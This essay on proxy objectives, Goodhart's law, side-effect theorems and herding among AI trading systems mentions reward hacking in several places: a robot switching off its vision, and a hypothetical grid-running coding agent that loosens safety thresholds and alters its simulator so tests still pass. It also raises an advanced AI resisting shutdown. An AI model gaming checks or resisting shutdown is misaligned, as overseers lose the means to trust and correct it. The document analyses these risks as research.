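# Proxy goals and unintended side effects in deployed optimisation systems

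## What a proxy objective is and what it means to understand its side effects

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a company gives an automated system to raise or lower, in place of what the company really wants. Firms use such systems to trade shares, set prices, order stock and route delivery vans. A firm's real goal, such as still being in business in ten years, is rarely available as a number that a computer can read every night, so engineers pick a number that usually moves with it. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, gives everyday examples: clicks stand in for what readers like, pupils' test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime. The system then improves the number, sometimes by harming things the number leaves out. People disagree about whether those who build these systems understand the resulting damage, and much of the disagreement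 is about what "understand" means.

### An invented retailer

Suppose a grocery chain lets a computer system order its stock. Every night the system decides how many cases of each product to order and when the supplier should deliver them. The chain scores the system on how low it keeps the cost of holding stock and how large a share of customers' orders it fills.

That score is the objective, the quantity the engineers built the system to improve. It is also a proxy, because the directors do not care about holding costs for their own sake. Optimisation is the search in which the system compares possible ordering plans and takes the one that scores best. The score has no term for whether suppliers stay solvent, how hard the warehouse staff work, or how long the shops could keep selling if deliveries stopped. A change the system causes in any of these is a side effect.

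Suppose customers buy 100 cases of a product a day, and holding a case costs 2p a day. With one delivery of 700 cases a week, stock falls steadily from 700 to zero, so it averages 350 cases and costs £49 a week to hold. With 100 cases delivered every morning, the average is 50 and the cost is £7. Customers get their groceries either way, so the system chooses daily deliveries and saves the chain £42 a week. If the supplier pays for the lorry, at £60 a trip, its weekly bill rises from £60 to £420. The system's score still improves, because it counts the chain's saving but not the supplier's extra £360. (Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people other than those who made the decision.) The staff also unload seven lorries a week instead of one, and the back room never holds more than a day's stock.

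### Where the idea comes from

Concern about proxy objectives predates machine optimisation. In 1971 Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management, and according to *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73*, the Bank of England and the Treasury followed unpublished money-supply objectives from that year. These objectives were a proxy for what officials wanted, which was low inflation. A first-person account in Charles Goodhart's voice, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), explains that each central bank tended to target the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income. The relation then broke down. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England paper, compared forecasts with events up to early 1974 and found that total holdings of M3, a broad measure that includes bank deposits, had grown persistently faster than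 the equations predicted.

Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank, drew the lesson at a conference in Sydney in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. This became Goodhart's law, which most people now meet in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart himself made little of it, calling it "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview for a book on box-ticking, whose author quotes him in Radix UK's *Big data*. According to the reposted account, he based it on only limited observation. The British episode isn't a clean demonstration of the law either, because the Bank's paper pointed to changes in how the deposit banks behaved after the 1971 reforms, and those might have happened without any target.

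Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) made the remark more exact in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Let G(s) be how good a state of the world s actually is for the decision-maker, and M(s) the value of the measure in that state. The decision-maker does not know enough to act on G, and so selects states in which M is high. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation breaks the statistical link between M and G. Manheim and Garrabrant identify four mechanisms by which this can happen.

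The retailer's problem is closely related to this but not quite the same. The British officials' proxy stopped tracking what it stood for, whereas the retailer's score may still track how cheaply and reliably it stocks its own shelves, even as its suppliers go out of business.

The people who cause a Goodhart effect can sometimes understand it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, modelled a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest data and publishes it. The people it will score then alter their data, at some cost to themselves, to get a better prediction. This makes the predictions too high by an amount that follows from the formula's coefficients and the cost of cheating, so a statistician who knows that cost can correct the predictions in advance. Knowing the cost is a large assumption, because outside a model somebody has to find it out.

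Also in 1975, the *Academy of Management Journal* published an essay on the human version of the problem, and *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updated its examples. In one, a health insurer wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Patients complained about underpayments but rarely about overpayments, so new clerks soon learned the office norm: "When in doubt, pay it out!"

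Kerr is ambivalent about how well managers understand what they reward. He expects most managers who examine their reward systems to be surprised by what they find. Yet he also lists hypocrisy among the reasons that rewards don't match stated goals, which implies that some rewarders were getting the behaviour they wanted all along. In a postscript, he wonders whether his essay told readers much they didn't already know.

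In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) added the term "negative side effects" to machine learning's list of standard problems. Their example is a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also contains electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything the robot might damage. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest, and that a system optimising it may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage". The retailer's £42 is an advantage of that kind.

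### Side effects, reward hacking and plain faults

Amodei and colleagues distinguish side effects from reward hacking, in which a system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. Their cleaning robot, rewarded for seeing no mess, might switch off its own vision. Similarly, if orders for out-of-stock products count as unfilled, the retailer's system could delist every product on the day it ran out, provided it controlled the catalogue. Customers could no longer order those products, so the share of orders filled would rise even though customers still couldn't get what they wanted.

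With the daily deliveries, by contrast, the score is accurate: customers do get their groceries and the stock does cost less to hold. The damage is to things the score doesn't measure. Both a side effect and a hack can continue for years while the score stays excellent, whereas a plain software fault can make the score worse. If a bug makes the system read cases as single tins and order 24 times too much, holding costs rise sharply and the score drops, so an engineer who watches only the score will still see that something is wrong.

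Researchers do not always separate these terms cleanly. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) credits Skalse and colleagues with the first formal definition of reward hacking, which calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true goal. By that definition, the retailer's score is hackable if the chain cares about its suppliers, because moving from weekly to daily deliveries raises the score and lowers the true value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it as reward hacking when a drone earns its reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. Under the older classification, that looks more like a side effect.

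The broad usage has a drawback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes most practical reward functions as hackable to some degree, but as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, calling a reward function hackable does not establish whether the trained system will do good or harm. The narrower usage of Amodei and colleagues is also more practical, because it separates problems that need different remedies. The retailer can stop the delisting trick by fixing how it measures filled orders. The supplier's losses do not come from a fault in that measurement, so the retailer has to either add something to the objective that it never measured or accept the losses.

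### Foreseeing, detecting and explaining

Saying that designers "do not understand" a side effect can mean that they failed to predict it, failed to notice it once it occurred, or do not know its cause. The retailer can fail in any one of these ways without the other two.

The chain can foresee a side effect on its suppliers without detecting or explaining it. A veteran buyer predicts that some small dairies will fail within two years, because some have failed every time the chain tightened its ordering. She doesn't know why they fail, and nobody notices when the first one closes because nobody at head office reads the dairies' accounts.

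The chain has detected a harm to its staff that it did not predict and cannot explain. A survey shows that back injuries have risen at two warehouses, but nobody can tell whether the ordering system, a new manager or the local labour market caused the rise.

As for resilience, government auditors find that the shops could keep selling for barely a day if a port closed. No one at the chain had predicted or noticed this, but when the auditors ask, an engineer is able to explain it after an afternoon's work. The system sets its safety stock from the delivery delays of the past two years, and no port closed in that time.

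In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) claim that designers cannot feasibly anticipate every negative side effect and write it into a system's model beforehand. One of their examples is a self-driving car that its makers tested carefully for obeying traffic rules and yielding to pedestrians. It drives fast through puddles, which is optimal for travel time but soaks people on the pavement. They also mention a robot vacuum cleaner that caught the hair of a woman asleep on her floor in South Korea, a hazard that emerged only once the product was in use in Asia. These cases show that careful teams miss some side effects, but not how often, because they deliberately consider only side effects discovered after deployment and grant that designers could have anticipated or caught others during development.

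They also distinguish observing a side effect from recognising it as harm, a distinction that applies to firms as well as machines. A robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without recognising it as damage. A retailer may hold all the data about its suppliers' late invoices but file it under "accounts payable" without recognising the harm. Knowledge within a firm may also be divided, with the buyer, the engineer and the warehouse manager each holding a piece that the others lack. Even full understanding doesn't guarantee that a firm will prevent the harm. A chain could foresee, detect and explain the ruin of its dairies and still decide that low milk prices justified it.

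Three tests follow for any reported case:

- Was a proxy being optimised?
- Did the harm fall on something that the proxy left out?
- Which kind of understanding was missing: foresight, detection or explanation?

The tin-counting bug does not qualify, because it damaged the score itself. Kerr's insurer meets the criteria for a proxy and for harm, although it used clerks instead of a machine, and a count of complaints could not register the money it overpaid. As for understanding, the clerks could easily have explained what was happening, but Kerr does not record whether anyone above them knew. That gap is typical, because harm is often visible from outside a company, while evidence of what the designers knew is in internal documents and people's memories.

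### Rules, optimisers and learned models

How hard a side effect is to explain depends partly on the type of system that produced it. The simplest ordering system is a hand-written rule, such as ordering 500 cases when fewer than 200 remain. Anyone can read the rule, and only the people who tune its numbers do any optimising. With a mathematical optimiser, engineers write down an objective and limits, such as lorry space and shelf space, and a program searches for the plan that scores best within them. The engineers can read every line, but when 30,000 products compete for the same lorries, they may be unable to predict the plan without running the program. A learned model has no such lines to read. A training procedure adjusts a great many internal numbers until the outputs fit past data, but it doesn't give reasons for their values. Many real systems combine these approaches, for example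 by feeding a learned forecast of demand into an optimiser that works within hand-written limits.

Learning from data can also introduce a proxy that nobody chose. Thomas describes a model for predicting strokes from medical records in which accidental injuries and colonoscopies were strong predictors. The records showed who had seen a doctor, had the tests and received the billing code, rather than who had suffered a stroke, so the model was largely identifying people who use a lot of health care. In that case, researchers could look at the predictors, see that they were absurd and trace the cause.

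Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Each day the retailer's system would observe its stock and recent sales, place an order, and receive a number such as

r = −(h × cases in stock + p × orders unfilled),

where h is the cost of holding a case and p the penalty for failing a customer. Training shifts the system's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, towards orders that more reward tends to follow, added up over many days. Engineers usually let it practise in a simulator first. Nobody tells it to prefer daily deliveries; it arrives at them because they pay. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts the general point, the policy optimises the reward that the engineers implemented, whatever intent they had in mind. A supplier's bankruptcy can affect the training only if it leaves orders unfilled, and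 then only as a lower number. In a simulator whose suppliers always deliver, it cannot affect the training at all.

There are three main views on whether designers understand how their systems affect the things their objectives leave out. The first is that a strong optimiser will sacrifice whatever its objective omits, so people can't foresee everything they will lose unless they can list everything they value. The second is that each firm may understand its own system well enough, but the harm comes from many systems acting together, as when small changes in shops' orders grow into violent swings at the factory. The third is that failing dairies, sore backs and thin stocks are ordinary side effects of doing business, which designers either know about already or could find out about by asking.

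## The view that whatever the objective leaves out will be sacrificed

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish, so his food turned to gold too.

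This view holds that an optimiser will push the variables its objective omits to extremes, which is a stronger claim than that it will neglect them. Suppose a routing program scores plans by parcels delivered per van and can also set the length of drivers' breaks. Each minute cut from a break adds driving time, so the van can deliver slightly more parcels. The score has no term for tiredness, so a shorter break always scores higher, and the program cuts breaks to zero or a legal minimum.

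In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes what he calls the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. Control theorists, operations researchers, statisticians and economists all work this way, so the problem also applies to stock-ordering and routing software, whether or not it learns. Russell thinks people can seldom specify an objective completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as chess. His main example is social media, where he argues that algorithms rewarded for clicks learn to make users' clicks more predictable. He says only that this may be contributing to polarisation, so his case rests more on the general argument than on the example.

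### The formal model

Russell's "often" leaves open when the omitted variables go to extremes and when that does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model in which they could prove answers to both. It has five parts:

- The state of the world is a list of numbers, s = (s₁, s₂, …). Each number measures a feature that people care about, such as profit or drivers' rest, and more is always better.
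- True utility, U(s), is how good the state is when every feature counts.
- The proxy counts only some of the features, and rises with each one it counts.
- The cost, C(s), rises with every feature, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. This stands for limited money, time and materials.
- Each feature has a lower bound, a level below which it cannot fall.

In the model, the system starts from the present state and moves through possible states towards the highest value of the proxy, with almost no other restriction on its route.

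Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit representing users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

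If none of the four features can fall below zero, the best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.07 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their example, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The same happened whichever pair of features they put in the proxy.

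Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the system has settled on a state in which an omitted feature, say drivers' rest, is still above its lower bound.
2. Reduce rest slightly. The cost falls, because it depends on every feature, but the proxy stays the same, because it does not count rest.
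3. Spend the saving on a counted feature, such as parcels delivered. The cost function has no sudden jumps, so a small enough increase stays within the limit.
4. The proxy is now higher than before. The original state was therefore not the best one for the proxy, and the system cannot have settled there.

This applies to any omitted feature above its lower bound, so the system can settle only once every omitted feature has reached its lower bound.

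The second step is the most open to question when the theorem is applied to a real firm, because it assumes that every omitted feature uses up something that a counted feature could use instead. That is true of drivers' rest, which takes time, and of spare stock, which takes shelf space. But some omitted features also help the score. If rested drivers deliver more parcels an hour, cutting their breaks beyond some point lowers the proxy, and a system that has learned this will stop there. The model also assumes that the system can reach any possible state, whereas a real ordering system can directly change only quantities and delivery dates, and affects everything else through them.

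### A worked example

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines the model using an example with only two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, the limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero.

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the amount of the budget that feature uses, so high values use up much of it. The best choice is to split the budget evenly, so that 2^x and 2^y are both 10. Then x and y are each about 3.32, and the state is worth about 6.64. If nobody can measure beauty (y), the system maximises x alone. It reduces y to 0, where 2^y is still 1, which leaves 19 for 2^x. The system ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, a state worth only about 4.25.

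The points between the two show where the loss occurs:

| x (counted) | Largest y the limit allows | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last two units of y adds only a quarter of a unit of x. A person who valued both would refuse that trade, but a system that maximises only x will make it.

Whether people end up worse off depends on where they started. At (3, 3), which is worth 6, they have used only 16 of the 20 units of cost. If the system uses the remaining 4 before reducing y, true utility first rises to 6.58 and then falls to 4.25, a net loss of 1.75. (Neth notes that experiments with learned reward models have found similar curves.) If people start at (2, 2), which is worth 4, the same system and proxy leave them 0.25 better off, even though the system removes all the beauty.

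### When the sacrifice does harm overall

The first theorem therefore isn't enough to show that optimising a proxy is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this, and Neth gives a case in which optimising the proxy does no harm. In this case, x and y can't fall below zero, x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The system ends at x = 0 and y = 5. This sacrifices x, the omitted feature, but it also maximises true utility, because a unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x.

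Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell separate harmful cases from harmless ones with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level of true utility, the set of states that reach that level and meet the cost limit is closed and bounded, ignoring the lower bounds. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must either hit the cost limit or take utility below the chosen level. The harmless case fails this condition because one can keep giving up two units of x for one of y forever without losing utility.

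Their second theorem is that Compactness holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can reduce true utility to an arbitrarily low level. This means that, for any chosen level and any feature the proxy omits, optimisation will eventually take true utility to that level or below if the feature's lower bound is low enough.

Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if some lower bound is low enough, which it may not be in a given case. His two-feature example satisfies Compactness, yet people who start at (2, 2) still gain, because y cannot fall below zero. If y could fall to −1, the system would end at about x = 4.29, for a total of 3.29, and the same people would lose. The outcome therefore depends heavily on where the lower bounds are, and in a firm, law and contracts partly set them. A statutory rest break, for instance,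 limits how far a routing program can cut drivers' rest.

The condition is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose true utility can never fall below zero, and choose the level −1. Every state within the cost limit is then above that level, including states with arbitrarily negative features, so the set of qualifying states is unbounded. Neth illustrates this by passing x + y through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, and maximising x still leads to the same bad outcome, but Compactness fails.

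He proposes two replacements. The first, Minimal Balance, holds when every possible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. Optimising the proxy ends with every omitted feature at its lower bound, so the final state cannot be one of the best. The two-feature example satisfies Minimal Balance, since y is 3.32 in the best state. But the condition implies only that people miss the best outcome, and they can still gain overall, as those who started at (2, 2) did.

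The second condition, Actual Balance, compares the outcome with the present. It holds when some omitted feature is now above its lower bound and every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present one. When it holds, the first theorem implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example, the best state with y = 0 is worth 4.25, so the condition holds for people at (3, 3), who have 6, and fails for people at (2, 2), who have 4, which is right in both cases.

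Neth also measures the damage in two ways. The ideal proxy loss is the difference in value between the best state and the one the proxy leads to, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Discovering and pursuing what people really want is worth doing if the effort would lose less value than that. The actual proxy loss is the difference in value between the starting state and the final one, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

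Actual Balance improves on Compactness, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that the system will minimise a feature, and that every state with that feature minimised is worse than today, little remains to prove. Neth supports the condition by arguing that the world is already somewhat "well-rounded", and that there is some reason for the way things are. That is plausible for a retailer's suppliers, because a chain with no solvent suppliers has nothing to sell. It is less obvious for spare stock, since a chain might reasonably prefer to hold less of it and charge lower prices. Somebody has to check the condition for each firm and each feature.

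### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems concern the long run, and neither specifies how long that is. Neth says that nobody can calculate how fast the harm arrives without further assumptions about the path the system takes. A routing program may reach the damaging corner on the first night, or may never get near it because it stops searching after an hour.

The basic model also has no uncertainty. In an appendix, Neth shows that the results still hold if each feature is treated as an expected amount. But true utility then cannot depend on whether misfortunes occur together. Suppose a chain has ten dairies, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing this year. The expected number of failures is one whether the dairies fail independently or all fail together in a bad year, but the shops run out of milk only if they all fail together.

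The model also contains only one optimiser, and Neth lists strategic interaction among its omissions. It therefore cannot show what happens when several retailers' systems respond to one another's orders.

### Whether designers could know what will suffer

A retailer that accepts the model can predict that the things its objective omits will decline. But the theorem does not identify those things, and the retailer cannot protect them without knowing what they are.

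How much designers can foresee depends on why their objective is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the gaps to engineering and cognitive limits. In their recommender example, the designers know that diversity and well-being matter but omit them because they are hard to measure, so these designers can predict exactly what will suffer. Nobody can predict harm from a hazard they have never thought of, as when a robot vacuum cleaner caught a sleeping woman's hair. Both omissions look the same in their model, but only the second shows a failure of foresight.

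Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume in their model that, beyond the rise in the proxy, "the human has no idea how the robot will behave". The assumption makes the theorem more general, since the result holds whatever route the system takes, but it isn't evidence that the people who build ordering systems are equally ignorant.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a stronger argument that designers lack foresight. They imagine a very capable coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few power cuts and good results in simulated safety tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading passes a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Designers who spotted either trick could rule it out, but Marklund and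 colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

Marklund and colleagues support this view with a theorem about how much information a safe objective must contain. When the agent is capable enough, and each particular outcome is unlikely to be achievable, the designer must supply an impractically large number of bits. But the main version of the theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People routinely generalise. A buyer who knows that ruining a dairy is bad doesn't need to be told separately that ruining an egg farm is bad. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, and argue that generalising is unlikely to solve the problem. Even so, the argument is much more convincing for a superintelligent agent that controls a grid than for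 a program that chooses delivery dates.

### Proposed remedies and their difficulties

Adding the missing features to the objective may not be enough to repair it, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine a restaurant system with accurate data on both things its owners care about, the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. If the system weights the two wrongly, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

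In Neth's example, this happens with a less drastic result. If the system maximises 10x + y when the true value is x + y, it ends at about x = 4.18 and y = 0.86, for a true value of about 5.05. That is better than leaving y out of the objective, but worse than staying at (3, 3). Cross and colleagues prove only that damaging weights exist, not that designers are likely to choose them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest forbidding the system to change any feature that the proxy omits. Then, if the proxy values the included features correctly, any increase in the proxy also increases true utility. They concede that it is hard to stop a system from affecting a large and unknown set of features.

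They also suggest that people change the proxy as circumstances change. This requires a measure they call sensitivity, which is roughly how much true utility a feature adds per unit of cost. In Neth's example, the point (2, 4) uses the whole budget and is worth 6. Shifting a little cost from y to x at that point adds four times as much x as it removes of y, so x is a good proxy. The two sensitivities become equal at x = 3.32, and a designer who stopped there would have reached the best state. Beyond that point, x is a bad proxy.

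When there are more features, the designer repeatedly picks a proxy made of the most and least sensitive ones while the system holds the rest constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process reaches the best possible state, assuming Compactness, some conditions on the shapes of the utility and cost functions, and a system that doesn't waste resources.

Neth agrees that changing a proxy can sometimes help, but doubts that anyone could carry out this procedure. Any feature might need to enter the proxy at some stage, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. Calculating sensitivities also requires measuring true utility, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. It is difficult to hold the remaining features constant if nobody can measure them. The proof also relies on Compactness, which Neth rejects. Using several proxies is more practical,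 but all of them may miss the same unmeasured feature.

Russell would change the machine instead. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes systems that begin uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Under certain assumptions, such a system has reason to let people switch it off and to avoid disturbing things whose value it doesn't know. He lists one open problem as how a machine should make decisions that affect more than one person. A retailer would face this problem immediately, because a system that learned the directors' preferences perfectly might still bankrupt the dairies.

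Designers can also limit how hard the system optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy carrying very little information can improve on the starting point if designers constrain the system by the right amount. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and limit exist, but a firm would still have to find them.

Neth's own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", requires less knowledge than changing the proxy by sensitivity. People optimise the best proxy they have, stop as soon as things get worse overall, and then look for a better one. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. The method doesn't guarantee any improvement, since things might get worse from the first step, but it prevents a long decline.

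He has doubts about this too. A firm may have legal or institutional reasons to keep using a failing measure, and a more advanced AI system might resist being switched off. It is also hard to tell whether things are getting worse when much of what matters is unmeasured and the effects may arrive late. Even an obvious decline may have another cause. If dairies start to fail, the retailer's ordering system may be responsible, but so may a drought or a rival chain putting pressure on the same farms.

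## The view that the harm comes from many systems acting together

When dairies fail, the retailer in the invented example may be only one of several chains putting pressure on them, and each chain may do too little harm on its own to be noticed. On the second view, many serious side effects arise this way, from systems acting together in a combination that nobody designed.

The clearest statement of this view is *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech about finance given at the University of Exeter. Jonathan Hall asked what would happen if deep neural networks (learned models with many layers of internal numbers) chose and carried out trades by themselves. He is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, but he gave only his own views. He called the speech a thought experiment and said he was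 not describing anything he saw in markets at the time.

### Two imagined traders

Hall's first trader, Val, looks for assets whose market price differs from their fair value, the price that would reflect all available information. A firm trains it on past prices and economic data, adds limits on risk and losses, and refines it using feedback from people. When Val finds an underpriced share, it buys, which pushes the price towards fair value. Its trades therefore earn a return and make prices more accurate.

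The harm comes from Val's success. Investors move their money to whatever performs best, so human traders in the same markets lose their capital and leave. Hall saw this happen with trading on economic data releases. Early in his career, people prepared several possible trades and raced to make the right one, but he says no sensible person now expects to make money that way. Once firms agree on the best way to build a system like Val, nobody has a financial reason to back a different design. Hall thinks markets are resilient partly because of the limits of human traders, who know different things and reach different conclusions. A market full of Vals would price shares better on ordinary days, but a shock unlike anything in the training data could hit all of them at once.

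Hall adds two reasons to expect such a market to be brittle. The first is that a tiny change in input can drastically change a neural network's output. In one experiment, researchers altered a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a neural network classified it as a gibbon with extremely high confidence. Hall asks whether a tiny change in prices could similarly flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". The second is that as more money follows one strategy, firms need to borrow more to keep up their returns, so a change in conditions costs them more. Hall compares this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which almost collapsed in 1998 after financial crises in Asia and Russia. The fund used quantitative models, not neural networks, but its risk calculations left out periods as turbulent as 1987.

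The second trader, "Flo", analyses other traders' behaviour. Suppose a share is already priced below fair value, but a large fund will have to sell more of it tomorrow. Val would buy the share, whereas Flo would sell it and push the price further from fair value. Hall imagines a firm training Flo in a simulated market alongside other learning systems. Flo might learn to avoid competing with them, or learn that it can profit from sudden market moves and make them larger. The second habit might appear only during a market shock.

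Val is the better example of harm from many systems acting together, because one Val among thousands of different traders would do little damage. A single large Flo could be dangerous by itself, and its owner might discover the problem by testing it in a simulated crisis, as Hall recommends. Hall's argument about herding doesn't depend on the opacity of these systems, although he does call deep networks opaque and says that refining one with human feedback produces a reward function that nobody knows. Even if a hundred firms fully understood their models, those models might still all sell at once.

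### Returns as a proxy for a stable market

Hall connects this to Goodhart's law. Each trader tries to maximise its return, while the public good is a stable and efficient market. In ordinary conditions, pursuing returns supports the public good, because traders who profit from wrong prices also correct them. But a system trained on returns will pursue them even when doing so no longer supports stability, so "initial alignment might turn into eventual misalignment".

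This use of the law is slightly unusual because the public, not the trading firm, relies on the proxy. The public lets traders seek profit and expects a useful market to follow. The firm wants returns for their own sake, not as a stand-in for a stable market. For the firm, instability is an externality, and its returns can keep improving while the market becomes more fragile.

### The arithmetic of herding

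Herding occurs when many systems take the same action at the same time because they respond alike to the same signals. Its effect can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose 100 systems trade the same stock, and each system's daily order varies around zero with variance s², so a typical order to buy or sell is about s. Let r be the correlation between any two systems' orders, which is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

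The variance of the total has two parts. The 100 systems contribute s² each. Each system also pairs with 99 others, which gives 9,900 ordered pairs, and each pair contributes rs². The total is

100s² + 9,900rs² = 100s²(1 + 99r).

If the systems are independent, the variance is 100s² and the typical swing in total orders is 10s, because most of the buying and selling cancels out. At r = 0.3, the variance is 3,070s² and the typical swing is about 55s, or 5.5 times as large.

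| Correlation, r | Typical swing in total orders | Equivalent number of independent traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10s | 100 |
| 0.01 | 14s | 50 |
| 0.1 | 33s | 9 |
| 0.3 | 55s | 3.3 |
| 1 | 100s | 1 |

The last column gives the number of independent traders who would produce the same swing if they divided all the trading between them. Adding more systems barely reduces the swing. A thousand systems with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only about 3.3 independent traders.

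No test of a single system can reveal r, because r describes a relationship between two systems. A firm can measure s by watching how its own system trades, but rivals rarely share the models or orders it would need to measure r. Data from quiet periods can also mislead, because systems that usually trade differently may all reach their loss limits on the same bad day. Hall cites flash crashes, in which high-frequency traders set off waves of selling, as a precedent.

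The calculation leaves out how prices respond. Large swings in orders do little harm if patient investors will take the other side, but much more if falling prices trigger further sales. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) gives a simple formula for the second case. Suppose each fall triggers sales that cause a further fall κ times as large. An initial fall of 1% then grows to 1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ) per cent. That is 2% when κ is 0.5, 5% when it is 0.8 and 20% when it is 0.95. If κ reaches 1, the sum has no limit. A firm knows how strongly its own system reacts to a fall, but κ also depends on how much of the market follows similar rules and how far their sales move prices.

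Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England argued in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. She said the question was now also whether the financial system can observe and contain what models do together, not only whether firms can use them well. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design could cause herding.

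These are still concerns about the future. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In October 2025 Hall told MPs that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ease of buying and selling (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee's assessment that month considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

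### A simulation of automated wealth management

Kohli, an independent researcher, built a simulated market to find out what would make AI financial advisers sell together. His advisers follow written rules and are not language models, but he based the correlation between their opinions on published measurements of real models. They trade shares in 20 large American companies, with returns resampled from actual data for 1990 to 2022. Half of the advisers reduce a client's holdings when prices become volatile, and 30% halve the holdings once the client has lost more than 15% from a peak.

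His main measure is how far the advisers' own trading pushes the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was at least 0.62% when the advisers held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5%, and 2.16% when they held 15%.

Kohli found that the measure hardly changed when he replaced a market dominated by one AI provider with ten equal providers. Clients mostly respond to opinions about companies by moving money from one share to another, so shared opinions crowd them into the same shares without making them leave the market. The market-wide falls came from risk rules that triggered at the same time. Giving clients different settings for those rules reduced the measure by 52%, and spreading trades over five days reduced it by 24%. Combining both changes with a cap on the advisers' trading in times of stress reduced it by 63%.

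These results fit the second view closely. A rule that sells after a 15% loss is easy to read, its designer can explain it fully, and it protects the client. The harm depends on how many other clients have the same rule and when it triggers. In Kohli's comparison, advisers with the same opinions who reviewed clients once a month, on staggered dates, caused a fall only about half to two-thirds as large. The harm would also be hard to detect in ordinary statistics, because even advisers holding 15% of the market raised its annual volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%.

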